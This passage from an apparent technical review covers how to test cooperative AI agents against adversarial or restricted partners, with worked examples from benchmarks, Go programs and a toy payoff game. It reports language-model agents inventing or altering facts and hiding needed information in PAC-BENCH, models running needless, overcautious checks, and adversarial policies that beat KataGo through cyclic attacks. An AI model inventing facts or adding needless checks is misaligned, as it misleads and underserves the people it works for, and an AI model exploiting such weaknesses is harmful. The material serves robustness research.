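A partner that never gives way is thus a best response to a sufficiently cautious agent, so it satisfies the rationality constraint. But the cautious agent loses a point that it would have kept with a more considerate partner. Rationality only means that the partner pursues its own interests competently, so a rational partner may still lack goodwill.

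The tested agent can't prevent that loss, because the best it can do with a partner that keeps going is give way and take −1. An agent that always gives way therefore has zero regret. One that keeps going 5% of the time averages −1.45 and has a regret of 0.45, and one that always keeps going has a regret of 9. The stubborn partner is a good test of whether the agent limits its losses, but a developer shouldn't count the unavoidable −1 as a fault.

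Whether an action is rational depends on what the partner wants. A hijacked robot whose reward is the team's failure acts rationally when it blocks the plate dispenser. The rationality constraint excludes this behaviour only if the developer assumes that the partner shares the team's reward. That assumption is part of the threat model and doesn't follow from the mathematics of best responses.

### Language-model agents that work for different owners

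Language models increasingly act for people and companies with separate interests, so their partners may withhold information for legitimate reasons. *PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 scenarios in which two agents from different organisations must produce something together, such as a schedule or a table. Each agent has private information that the task requires and a rule about what it must not reveal. Another language model judges the conversation, which counts as a success only if the agents complete every part of the task and follow the privacy rules.

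In the main experiment, the partners were ordinary models following their owners' rules. Even so, pairs that GPT-5.1 started succeeded only 54% of the time on average, and pairs that Qwen-3-32B started succeeded 19% of the time. Park and colleagues examined 100 failed tasks and found that in 35, an agent had hidden details the other needed, and in 41, an agent had altered or invented facts, apparently because it could not reveal the real ones. A partner can therefore cause a task to fail while trying to respect privacy, and a test that includes only saboteurs would miss such failures.

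Park and colleagues also tried adversarial partners.

| Model under test | Success with ordinary partners (%) | Success with adversarial partners (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 54.3 | 53.2 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 30.3 | 29.0 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 19.8 | 6.0 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 18.5 | 7.7 |

They conclude that adversarial partners consistently reduce success. The drop is large for the two weaker models but about one percentage point for the other two. Each figure for ordinary partners is an average over 400 conversations, so chance alone could produce a difference that small.

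The figures for GPT-5.1 could mean that it resists bad partners, or that these partners weren't very bad. Neither the discussion of this result nor the appendix with the figures explains how the researchers built the adversarial partners or what those partners were meant to do. The second explanation seems more likely, because Park and colleagues had removed scenarios that an agent could complete without real help from its partner. A partner that withheld its information should therefore have made almost every task fail, so a success rate of 53% suggests that the adversarial partners mostly kept cooperating.

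### Partners that follow written rules

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by specifying the partner completely. The benchmark has 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions in a row about an unreliable partner. The model might delegate a job, pay to check the partner's work, help the partner improve, or do the job itself. The partner is a set of probabilities. In one scenario, it has a 70% chance of being good at each of several kinds of job, and the model has to learn from the results which ones the partner can do.

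The model knows these rules and costs, so Chu and Huang can calculate the best decision exactly. If the model has seen the history $h$ and chooses action $a$, its regret is

$$Q^*(h,a)-V^*(h)$$

where $Q^*$ is the expected total cost of that action followed by the best possible decisions, and $V^*$ is the lowest expected cost available. The calculation uses only what the model could know at the time. All of this regret is therefore avoidable, whereas cooperative regret compares an agent with a best response that already knows its partner.

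GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of the 324 scenarios, and Qwen3.8 27B did so in 56.5%. Many of the errors came from too much caution. In 32 scenarios where checking a partner before starting wasn't worth the cost, Claude Sonnet 5 checked anyway in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one of these scenarios, a check that cost 0.30 reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046.

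Sonnet could also be too short-sighted to learn from ordinary work. In a route-planning scenario, booking the routes of two advisers had a slightly lower immediate cost than relying on one (1.837 versus 1.860), but it hid which adviser had been right and so raised the expected total cost from 8.681 to 9.282. Sonnet chose the option with the lower immediate cost in 14 of 15 scenarios with this structure. A developer who looked only at how often Sonnet checks its partners would have concluded that it was careful.

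Chu and Huang also used 36 pairs of histories that differed in the evidence about the partner, or in how that evidence arose. Sonnet was right about whether to change its decision in all 36 pairs, but both of its decisions were optimal in only 86% of them. After a partner failed, for instance, it chose a safer contract, but a more expensive one than necessary. As with BATPAL's severity labels, better information about the partner didn't ensure a better response. Giving models the exact probabilities of the partner's hidden states helped little, and GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones.

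A scripted partner of this kind shows exactly where a decision went wrong, and a low score can't be attributed to a partner that made success impossible. But it is not a strong test, because the partner never looks for the tested model's weaknesses, and the model has far more information about the partner's habits than it would have about a real colleague's. An adversary could exploit Sonnet's tendency to make unnecessary checks by giving it many opportunities to make them, which a fixed script would do only by accident.

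A language model prompted to play the partner can react to the tested model, but its strength depends on how well it follows its instructions. It may refuse to do harm, stop pursuing its goal, or reveal its role in the first message. The tested model's failures with such a partner are still real, but a good score is weaker evidence because nobody has trained the partner to succeed.

A developer could make Chu and Huang's scenarios adversarial by searching for the combination of partner failure rates, costs and available checks that gives the tested model the highest regret. As with cooperative regret, the search would not favor a partner that is certain to fail, because a model that then does the job itself has zero regret.

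## Judging whether the search was strong enough

When an adversarial search fails to lower an agent's score, the agent may be robust or the search may have been weak. The score looks the same in both cases, so a developer needs evidence about the search itself.

### What a trained partner can prove

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, make the point formally for two-player zero-sum games. An agent's exploitability is the amount by which the most damaging opponent can push its return below $v^*$, the return that perfect play would guarantee. Nobody can calculate that opponent exactly in a game as large as Go. Timbers and colleagues train an opponent $\hat\mu$ instead and measure how much damage it does:

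$$v^*-V(\pi,\hat\mu)\ \le\ v^*-\min_{\mu}V(\pi,\mu)$$

An agent's true exploitability is the damage that the worst possible opponent could do to it. No trained opponent can do more, so the measured figure is a lower bound. A high figure proves that the agent has a weakness, but a low one doesn't rule one out, because this opponent may have missed it.

Cooperative regret works the same way. Let $C$ be the set of partners that the developer's restriction allows, and let $\widehat{\mathrm{BR}}$ be a trained best response. Then

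$$V(\widehat{\mathrm{BR}}(\hat\mu),\hat\mu)-V(\pi,\hat\mu)\ \le\ CR(\pi,\hat\mu)\ \le\ \max_{\mu\in C}CR(\pi,\mu)$$

The first inequality holds because the trained best response may fall short of the true one, and the second because the search may have missed a worse partner. Both errors make the agent look more robust than it is.

Two other errors can make the agent look less robust than it is. If the trained partner isn't in $C$, perhaps because it hadn't finished learning, the second inequality no longer applies. And if a developer runs twenty searches, plays a few games with each partner and reports the lowest average score, that score is low partly because of bad luck. Playing new games with the chosen partner corrects for this.

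To test how close the bound comes to a player's true exploitability, Timbers and colleagues attacked simple poker players whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. Their trained opponent won 100% of the possible amount from a player who always folds and 98.9% from one who plays at random, but only 69% from one who always calls. An older search designed for poker, which assumes that the other player will keep calling, won 99.1% from the player who always calls but only 64.6% from the random one. Neither search was better overall, but a tester who ran both and kept the higher figure for each player would have come within about 1% of the true value for all three.

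Timbers and colleagues' attack on a chess program failed in a more worrying way. The opponent they trained learned to exploit a version saved early in the program's training, but no later version. They think the opponent never won a game against the later versions, so it had no successes to learn from. They therefore don't conclude that those versions were robust.

### Two attacks on the same agents

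The clearest cooperative example comes from Lauffer and colleagues, who attacked seven frozen agents in unobserved STORM, the coin-matching game where players cannot see each other's position. They used the unrestricted search and both rational attacks, AP-RPG (lowest return) and PAIRED-A-RPG (highest regret).

In the table, AT is adversarial training, in which an agent learns alongside a partner trained to lower the agent's return, and AD is adversarial diversity. Methods marked RPG add the rationality constraint.

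| How the agent trained | Reward at end of training | Unrestricted attack | AP-RPG | PAIRED-A-RPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| AD-RPG | 0.98 | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| PAIRED-RPG | 0.93 | 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| AT-RPG | 0.65 | 0.0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| PAIRED | 0.13 | 0.0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| AT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AD | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The self-play agent's score barely fell under AP-RPG, so a developer who ran only AP-RPG would have passed the agent. But PAIRED-A-RPG found a partner with whom the agent earned 0.16.

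The attacks' different objectives don't explain the gap. AP-RPG's task was to find the rational partner with the lowest return. If the partner that PAIRED-A-RPG found is rational, it was also a valid answer to AP-RPG's problem, and a far better one than the partner AP-RPG found, so AP-RPG failed at its own task. Lauffer and colleagues don't explain why. The antagonist in PAIRED-A-RPG may help by rewarding the manipulator for any convention that some agent can work with, even before that convention has lowered the tested agent's return much.

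The weak search also gets the ranking wrong. AP-RPG's scores make the self-play and AD-RPG agents the two most robust of the seven, but PAIRED-A-RPG's scores make them the worst of the five agents that had learned anything. Each score is only an upper limit on what the agent would earn with its worst partner, so a higher score may only mean that the search for that agent's worst partner went badly. Taking the lower of the two rational scores for each agent gives a safer order, with PAIRED-RPG first at 0.84 and self-play fifth at 0.16.

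The unrestricted attack can't rank the agents at all, since its partner never collects a coin and every score is zero.

The zeros for AT and AD don't measure robustness either. Lauffer and colleagues report that self-sabotage ruined the training of both agents, and an agent that can't play the game scores zero with any partner. To interpret a zero, a developer needs to know what the agent earns with a cooperative partner, which the training column doesn't always show. The AT-RPG agent earned less in training (0.65) than under attack (0.88 and 0.72) because its training partner was trying to lower its score.

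The PAIRED-RPG agent's result of 0.84 also needs some caution, because the agent trained against much the same kind of search that later tested it. Its 0.85 against AP-RPG is not very useful as confirmation, because AP-RPG is too weak an attack.

### Attacks on Go programs

A program can often withstand one attack and fail against the next, as Go programs show. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using it since 2019, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the weaknesses they found.

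They trained their attacker against frozen versions of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network for an evaluation of any position, but it had no access to the network's parameters. To avoid the problem that stopped the chess attack, they trained it first against early, weaker versions and moved it on to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too soon and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the same attacker lost all 1,000 games. KataGo would have seemed safe if they had stopped there, but they repeated the search on the version with the new rule and found a different weakness. The second attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones and captures it all, often one move after KataGo detects the danger.

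This cyclic attack won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million steps per move, even though the attacker loses to amateurs.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions taken from the attack. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against a version that used 32 search steps per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the defended versions, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network using 4,096 steps per move.

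In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, and new attackers beat all of them. The first defence was the KataGo team's own, which by then had been running for longer. Tseng and colleagues retrained the old attacker and raised its win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the computation the defence had used. Another attacker found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games at 512 search steps.

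For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and repair for nine rounds. The final program lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained without access to any of the intermediate versions, won 81% of games at 512 steps. Training it took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program. The third defence used a different type of neural network from KataGo's, and cyclic attacks beat it too.

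Three of the intermediate versions in the second experiment had looked more robust than the others because their own attackers did badly. The final attacker beat all three, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that these versions were no more robust than the others. Their attackers had, on this account, become stuck at strategies that no small change would improve. Tseng and colleagues could see this only because they tried every attacker on every version, which takes little extra work once the attackers exist.

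Searching for a cooperative partner is harder than the search these attackers faced, because the partner must also be credible. There is little reason to expect a single search that finds no failures to be stronger evidence of robustness in Overcooked than it was in Go.

### Repeating and varying the search

Reinforcement learning depends on chance, so the same search can find a flaw in one run and miss it in the next. If each search finds a particular flaw with probability $p$, then $n$ independent searches all miss it with probability

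$$(1-p)^n$$

Suppose a search finds the flaw 30% of the time. Five searches will all miss it $0.7^5\approx17\%$ of the time, and ten will all miss it $0.7^{10}\approx3\%$ of the time. A developer who wants the chance of missing the flaw to be below 1% needs 13 searches.

Nobody knows $p$ for a flaw that hasn't been found. Ten failed searches don't rule out a flaw that each search has a 26% chance of finding, since all ten would miss it about 5% of the time. If each search has only a 3% chance of finding the flaw, all ten will miss it 74% of the time.

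The formula also requires the searches to be independent, and using different random seeds doesn't guarantee that. Timbers and colleagues ran their chess attack three times and got similar results, presumably because each attacker had too few wins to learn from. Running the attack 300 times might have failed for the same reason.

Varying the attack's objective protects better against this kind of failure than repeating one attack. Suppose one attack never finds a certain flaw and another finds it half the time. Ten runs of the first will always miss it, while five runs of each will miss it only $0.5^5\approx3\%$ of the time. In STORM, a few runs of each of the two rational attacks would probably have been more useful than many runs of AP-RPG.

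The attacker's starting point also affects what a search finds. Tseng and colleagues began some searches from an early version of the old attacker, before it had learned the cyclic attack, to encourage it to explore. One of these searches found the weakness with the two stones, but another rediscovered the cyclic attack in a new form. Starting from an earlier version therefore gives a search a chance to find a different weakness but doesn't guarantee that it will.

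More training can also strengthen a search. A developer should plot the tested agent's score against the attacker's training steps. If the score is still falling when training ends, the agent's worst-case score is probably lower than the search found. A flat curve is harder to interpret, since the attacker may have found the agent's worst partner or may have got stuck before finding it.

Some kinds of extra effort don't help. Wang and colleagues found that letting their Go attacker look further ahead stopped helping at about 600 search steps per move and may have hurt beyond that.

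The amount of search effort is itself a useful result. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, because the worst opponent beats both every time. They differ in how long an opponent takes to learn to beat them. Tseng and colleagues report the computation used for each attack as a share of the computation used to train the defended program, and a cooperative test could do the same. Reporting that ten searches of 50 million steps found no partner with a score below 150 points is far more informative than calling the agent "robust".

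### Testing the search on known flaws

A developer can measure $p$ by planting a flaw. In Overcooked, for instance, they could modify a copy of the tested agent so that it freezes whenever a plate sits on one chosen counter. They would then run the planned attack on this copy several times and count how often it finds a partner that puts a plate there. If the attack finds the planted flaw in three runs out of ten, a single clean result on the real agent is only weak evidence that it has no similar flaw.

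A permitted partner must be able to trigger the planted flaws, or the attack cannot find them. The flaws should also vary in difficulty. An agent that freezes at the first plate is easy to catch, while one that freezes only when two pots are full and a plate is in the corner may escape every search. Flaws that arise in training may be harder to find than any a developer thinks to plant, so the measured $p$ should be treated as an optimistic estimate.

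Agents with known flaws can serve the same purpose. The self-play agent in STORM is now a useful target for new rational attacks, because an attack that leaves it at 0.96 has missed a partner that is known to exist. Timbers and colleagues used the simple poker players in this way. Their results also showed which kind of player the search handled badly, which an average over many targets would have hidden.

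### People, best responses and ordinary partners

Human attackers can generalise from a weakness in ways that a trained partner doesn't. A Go expert on Wang's team studied the cyclic attacker's game records and learned to play the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. He also beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program. The trained attacker, which had practised only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, so a tester who relied on that figure would have thought Leela Zero fairly safe.

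People don't always find more than a search does. In the robot study that used RIGID, an expert attacker found nothing outside the frontier the search had found. The two work best in sequence, with the search finding odd behaviours and a person working out what they have in common and where else they might occur. In a cooperative task, the person also needs the same restriction as the trained partner, because otherwise they can just stand in front of the plates.

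When an attack succeeds, the developer still has to show that a better agent would have done well with that partner. Lauffer and colleagues' table gives the tested agents' scores but not the antagonist's, so it doesn't show how much of the self-play agent's loss was avoidable. Pairing the PAIRED-RPG agent with the same partner would be one way to find out. If it scored 0.8, at least 0.64 of the loss would have been avoidable.

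Ordinary partners can also show that an attack was too weak. Suppose a cooking agent scores between 150 and 230 points with a set of self-play agents and hand-written programs, and a trained adversary only lowers its score to 180. If the partner that produced the 150 satisfies the restriction, the agent's worst case is 150 or lower, and the adversary has failed to find it. The attack that Timbers and colleagues tried on a chess program would probably have failed this check. Even with search, the program couldn't beat the standard chess program Stockfish above level 5, so a more damaging opponent than the trained one was already available.

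### Choosing partners for coverage

A set of ordinary partners is a better baseline if it covers many ways of playing. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a toolkit that generates such a set and then selects partners from it. ZSC stands for zero-shot coordination, which means working with a partner without having practised together.

The toolkit generates partners by giving each one preferences. It starts with a list of events in the game, such as picking up a particular ingredient, and adds a random bonus or penalty for a few of them to the game's own reward:

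$$r_w=r+\sum_j w_j\,\phi_j$$

Here $r$ is the game's reward, $\phi_j$ records whether event $j$ has just happened, and $w_j$ is the positive or negative weight the partner gives that event. A second agent trains alongside the partner on the game's reward alone and becomes its approximate best response. The second agent's score is therefore evidence of how well an agent can do with that partner.

Wang and colleagues keep $r$ in the formula to prevent sabotage, and they limit the size and number of the weights. How well this works depends on those limits. A partner that earns more from holding a plate than from serving soup may never let go of the plate. A low score for the best response to that partner would reveal the problem.

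Random preferences produce many partners that call for the same response. One cook may like fetching onions from the left and another from the right, but if both leave the plating to their teammate, they test the same skill. ZSC-Eval therefore selects partners whose best responses differ. It describes each best response by how often each event occurs when it plays, and measures the diversity of a set by the determinant of the matrix of similarities between them. For two best responses with similarity $c$, scaled so that identical behaviour has a similarity of 1, this is

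$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1&c\\c&1\end{pmatrix}=1-c^2$$

The two onion fetchers need the same best response, so $c=1$ and their diversity is zero. If the second partner instead does the plating and needs someone to fetch onions, the two best responses may share no events, in which case $c=0$ and the diversity is 1. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, sets of partners chosen this way required more varied responses than sets chosen for the partners' own variety. The toolkit also adds partners saved at earlier points in training and scores the tested agent by how close it comes to the best response to each partner.

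Partners of this kind are more practical than adversaries in one respect: every agent can face the same ones, so a difference between two agents' scores can't be caused by one attacker getting stuck. But the toolkit chooses partners without using information about the tested agent, so if a partner happens to expose a weakness, the toolkit won't explore it further. It also misses conventions that the list of events doesn't describe. If the list records plates and onions but not which way a cook walks, the counterclockwise partner will appear only by chance.

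Even with varied partners, a failure may not show up in the team's reward. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) tested a language-model agent in Overcooked with unfamiliar partners that had different preferences. Besides the reward, the study counted how often the agent correctly identified what its partner was doing but still chose a job that didn't fit. Some simple rules for when to replan earned about the same reward as the paper's method, but only by replanning more than 100 times per episode. An attack that searches for low reward would not have flagged this frequent replanning.

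### Finding failures without an adversary

A tester can also keep the partner unchanged and search for difficult situations. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) proposes a method called DisQ, short for "disagreeing Q-values". It applies to agents trained by Q-learning, which estimate the total reward they can expect after each action (the Q-value).

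Agents that share a reward should expect roughly the same future. If one expects 100 points from a starting position and its teammate expects 20, at least one of them is wrong about what the team will do. DisQ takes each agent's highest Q-value in a starting state $s$ and adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

$$D(s)=\sum_{i<j}\Big|\max_a Q_i(s,a)-\max_a Q_j(s,a)\Big|$$

Each agent calculates its Q-values from what it can observe of $s$. The tester runs an episode only if $D(s)$ exceeds a threshold, which Gross and colleagues set so that about one starting state in ten passes. Checking a state takes little computation because it doesn't require playing the game first.

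The experiments used DisQ with two ways of generating starting states: random sampling and a genetic algorithm that combines and alters the states with the lowest rewards so far. An episode counted as a failure if its reward fell in the lowest 5% of rewards from random starting states. The table shows results for a task in which one agent can speak but not move, and has to direct another to the right landmark. Each agent had trained its own network.

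| Method | Episodes run | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25,000 | 1,250 | 5.0% |
| Random with DisQ | 4,310 | 491 | 11.4% |
| Genetic | 25,000 | 2,691 | 10.8% |
| Genetic with DisQ | 4,444 | 1,008 | 22.7% |

With either generator, DisQ roughly doubled the share of episodes that ended in failure. The genetic algorithm without DisQ found the most failures in total, so DisQ is most useful when running episodes takes a lot of time or compute.

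The benefit of DisQ varied across tasks. In one three-agent task where the agents shared a network, adding it to random sampling lowered the failure rate from 5.0% to 3.4%. In a zombie-fighting game, where the starting position has little effect on the outcome, it made no practical difference. It worked less well on agents that had trained only briefly, because their Q-values were still poor estimates. It also misses any disagreement that develops later in an episode.

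Every agent is trying to help, so these failures can't be sabotage by a test partner. But a low reward doesn't prove poor coordination. A team that starts far from its landmarks will earn less however well it cooperates. Gross and colleagues also acknowledge that their criterion can't distinguish bad teamwork from one agent's own mistakes. Training a better team on the same starting states would show which losses were avoidable, as a best response to an adversarial partner does.

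DisQ also tests the agents only with the teammates they trained with, so it would miss a cook that fails when an unfamiliar teammate walks the other way. It could find a cook that freezes when a plate starts on an unusual counter, if the cook's Q-values are inaccurate in that state.

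## Should test partners be restricted? The criteria on one game

A thorough search is useful only if it looks for the right kind of partner. The restrictions described so far define the right kind differently, so they can lead to different partners and different repairs for the same game and agent.

The following common-payoff game is an example with invented numbers. The tested agent chooses the row and always plays A, although B is available. The partner chooses the column.

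| | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −3 | −2 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −3 | 0.5 |

C and D are conventions that each work perfectly with one row. E is sabotage. F is a clumsy version of D that works with the same row but earns less. Suppose 90% of people play C, 8% play F and 2% play D, so F is a common mistake and D is a sensible convention that few people use.

### Which partner each criterion selects

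| What the search looks for | Columns allowed | Partner selected | Agent's score | Best possible score with that partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest return, no restriction | all | E | −3 | −3 |
| Highest regret | all | F | −2 | 0.5 |
| Lowest return, rational partners | C, D | D | 0 | 1 |
| Lowest return, competence of at least 0.8 | C, D | D | 0 | 1 |
| Lowest return, played by at least 5% of people | C, F | F | −2 | 0.5 |

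The agent's regret is 2.5 with F, 1 with D, and zero with C and E. Rationality excludes E and F because D earns more than both with either row. The 5% cut-off instead admits the mistake and excludes the rational convention.

ROTATE's weighted objective, which adds $\lambda$ times the best possible score to the regret, gives F a total of $2.5+0.5\lambda$ and D a total of $1+\lambda$, so D scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds 3. A developer would therefore test with F at a weight of 2 and with D at a weight of 4. The formula that guarantees a competence of 0.8 gives a much larger weight, $(0.8+3)/(1-0.8)=19$, because it has to hold for any game with the same highest and lowest returns.

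The competence row of the table is for a partner that plays the same column every time. A partner that plays D 60% of the time and F 40% of the time earns $0.6+0.4\times0.5=0.8$ with row B, so it also meets the bound. This partner is more damaging than D, because the tested agent earns −0.8 with it. But the partner isn't rational, since it would earn more with any teammate by always playing D.

A partner can also be rational without being competent. A partner that chooses between C and D by coin toss is a best response to a teammate who chooses rows by coin toss. But no teammate can earn more than 0.5 with it, so it fails the competence bound.

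### Rational or competent?

In October 2025, Lauffer and colleagues wrote that neither ROTATE nor GOAT offered a complete framework for preventing self-sabotage across all adversarial methods, as their own condition is meant to.

In the revised text of ROTATE, Wang and colleagues answer that neither condition implies the other. The partner that mixes D and F and the partner that tosses a coin both confirm this.

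The choice between the two conditions depends on which error would be worse. Rationality rules out a partner that gives up any reward for no reason, however little, such as the partner that mixes D and F. A competence bound would allow that partner unless the developer raised the bound to 1. But competence measured throughout the game rules out a partner that turns obstructive after a failed handshake, and rationality alone would not exclude it.

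A developer could require partners to meet both criteria. In this game, that leaves partners who play one convention, C or D, at least 80% of the time and the other the rest of the time. The most damaging of them always plays D. The drawback is a narrower search, because the combined rule also excludes every partner that fails only one criterion.

### What each result tells a developer to fix

The partner that plays E gives the developer nothing to fix in the agent, because row B would also have earned −3. If the harm a hostile teammate can do is unacceptable, the developer has to change something other than the agent, such as what a teammate is allowed to do.

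D and F both show that the agent never plays B, even with partners who call for it. Lauffer and colleagues defend the rational partner by saying it teaches the agent "something actionable", and in this game the partner that plays F does too. F makes the flaw look more serious than D does, because part of the agent's apparent loss of 2.5 points comes from the partner's poor choice of F over D.

Acting on either result could make the agent worse. If the agent meets each person for a single round, always playing A earns it an average of

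$$0.9\times1+0.08\times(-2)+0.02\times0=0.74$$

Always playing B would earn 0.06. An agent trained to minimise its worst regret over all four columns would play A two times in seven and average about 0.25 with these people. An agent trained to do the same over only the two rational columns would play A half the time and average 0.40. The original agent does as well as any agent could with these people in a single round. It does have a weakness, but removing it would lose more than it gains.

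The result changes if the agent plays ten rounds with the same person and sees what that person does. It can then start with A and switch to B after seeing D or F. With someone who always plays F, it earns −2 in the first round and 0.5 in each of the other nine, for a total of 2.5, whereas always playing A would lose 20 points. With someone who always plays D, it earns a total of 9 instead of 0. Since F is four times as common as D, learning to handle F is worth an average of 1.8 points per person and learning to handle D is worth 0.18, so the likelihood cut-off selects the more valuable repair in this case.

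That calculation treats F as a habit. If F is a slip by people who normally play C, no one always plays F, so the cut-off has produced a partner that doesn't exist. Suppose a person slips with probability $\delta$ in each round. Row A then earns $1-3\delta$ on average and row B earns $0.5\delta$, so A is better until people slip about 29% of the time. An agent that switched to B after one slip would be making a mistake. To tell a habit from a slip, the developer needs records of the same people over several rounds, not just a table of how often people make each choice.

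### The case for restriction

A restricted test can show that a failure was the agent's fault. An agent that always plays A, one that always plays B and one that mixes them would all score −3 with E, so an unrestricted test could not rank them. With rational partners, their lowest scores are 0, 0 and 0.5, so the restricted test can also rank the mixing agent above the other two. The unrestricted search in Lauffer and colleagues' coin-matching experiment could not rank the agents because it had the same problem as the test with E.

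Restricting the partners also keeps training from filling up with ones who teach the agent nothing. To avoid such partners, *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) suggests either using regret or allowing only partners with whom at least two policies earn different returns.

This limit is very weak when a search can generate any partner. In the four-column game it excludes E, but a partner that plays E 99% of the time and F otherwise passes, because row A earns −2.99 with it and row B earns −2.965. The limit is more useful for choosing among a fixed set of partners already trained to do the task, which is what Villin and colleagues intended it for.

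The researchers tested this in two kitchens. They gave ten training partners different attitudes to sharing and risk, within a range chosen to keep the partners varied but cooperative. One agent trained with an emphasis on the partners that gave it the lowest return, another on those that gave it the highest regret, and a third on all partners equally. With unseen partners, the three averaged 195.7, 172.2 and 151.4 points. Emphasizing low-return partners therefore did no harm here and may have worked better than emphasizing high-regret ones, although each average comes from only three training runs.

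In the ROTATE experiments, by contrast, agents trained with freely generated lowest-return partners did badly in most tasks. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different kitchens and partners, but it suggests that excluding hopeless partners matters more than whether the rest are chosen for low returns or high regret.

Villin and colleagues also show how training can go wrong when a worst case dominates it. They trained agents on three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agent trained for the highest worst-case return practised only with a partner that always defected. It earned 3 points with this partner, the most possible, but had not learned how to respond to cooperation. With one of the other partners, it earned 9 points less than a best response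 would have. The largest such gap for the agent trained on regret was 3.79 points.

The results only partly favor regret, because the first agent had the higher average with 512 unseen partners (8.34 compared with 7.96), all of which resembled the training set. An agent that doesn't know how to cooperate can still score well on average in a game that often rewards defection.

Preparing an agent for bad partners may also make it do worse with good ones. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) suggests that two methods that prepare agents for a broad range of teammates, including suboptimal or uncooperative ones, may be less effective for that reason in kitchens where each cook has to keep strictly to a role. The paper offers this explanation after the fact and did not test it separately, but the four-column game works the same way. Each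 time the agent plays B to guard against F or D, it gives up a point with the people who play C.

A test with a restricted partner can still be hard. Wang and colleagues argue that once a partner is competent, it should drive the tested agent's score as low as possible, because a low score then suggests a convention the agent hasn't learned. They can prove that their objective limits how incompetent a partner becomes, but they acknowledge that they have no theory of why that limit helps the agent learn.

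### People make mistakes

Critics of the rationality constraint can object that a search limited to rational partners never tries column F, which is four times as common as D among the people in the example and does far more damage. A search with a competence bound of 0.8 also never tries F. A developer who relied on either restriction would report a worst score of 0 or −0.8 for an agent that will score −2 with some users.

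This is a good argument against using rationality as the only test for an agent that will work with the public, but it does not justify unrestricted search. An unrestricted search would report E, which no one in the example plays, and leave out F. For assistive robots, He and colleagues make the same distinction. They consider purely adversarial behaviour unlikely in practice and focus on movements that look natural but still make the robot fail.

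A tester can include mistakes by adding them to a competent partner at a known rate. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) does this in Overcooked. With a set probability, the partner takes one fixed action, such as moving in the same direction each time, and otherwise follows its trained policy. The tester plots the share of the original score that the team keeps as the probability rises, averaging over 200 episodes at each level. The paper reports that agents trained to avoid risk kept their performance under these disturbances.

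In the four-column game, the always-A agent keeps 76% of its score if a partner who normally plays C slips to F 8% of the time. The developer knows exactly how much of the partner's behaviour is error and can calculate how well another agent would have coped. But the paper uses conspicuous errors to make the effect easy to see, and people rarely fail by walking in one direction at random moments, since their mistakes tend to come when the task is busiest.

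A partner built around human limitations might reproduce this better. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) gives simulated partners some of the mental shortcuts and physical limits of a person who is new to a shared control task. The benefit is unproven so far, as agents trained this way did about as well as agents trained with two standard population methods when all were tested with the same partners. Those partners were all artificial, and their limits stayed fixed during play, whereas people adapt to a teammate over time. The paper presents its partners as a starting point for later training with people.

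### Teammates may be compromised

A hijacked robot won't stay within a competence bound, so a test that excludes E leaves that case untested. Villin and colleagues accept that the lowest return is the right measure when a team must never fall below a certain level, and give the example of avoiding deaths in surgery. A failed operation harms the patient just as much when no other robot could have saved it.

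Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, take this position for teams in which a member may malfunction or come under attack. They contrast their setting with work on unfamiliar teammates, which assumes that everyone shares a goal. ROTATE is part of that work, and Wang and colleagues defend their competence bound by assuming that an agent's future teammates will act in good faith.

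The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because research on faulty teammates also restricts the attackers. Li and colleagues allow only one compromised agent, and it must be the same agent for the whole episode, but they do not restrict how that agent behaves.

That works well in a team of five, where four agents can make up for the fifth. In the four-column game, the tested agent has only one teammate and cannot respond once that teammate plays E. The −3 then comes from the hazard, and a developer should report it separately from the agent's faults.

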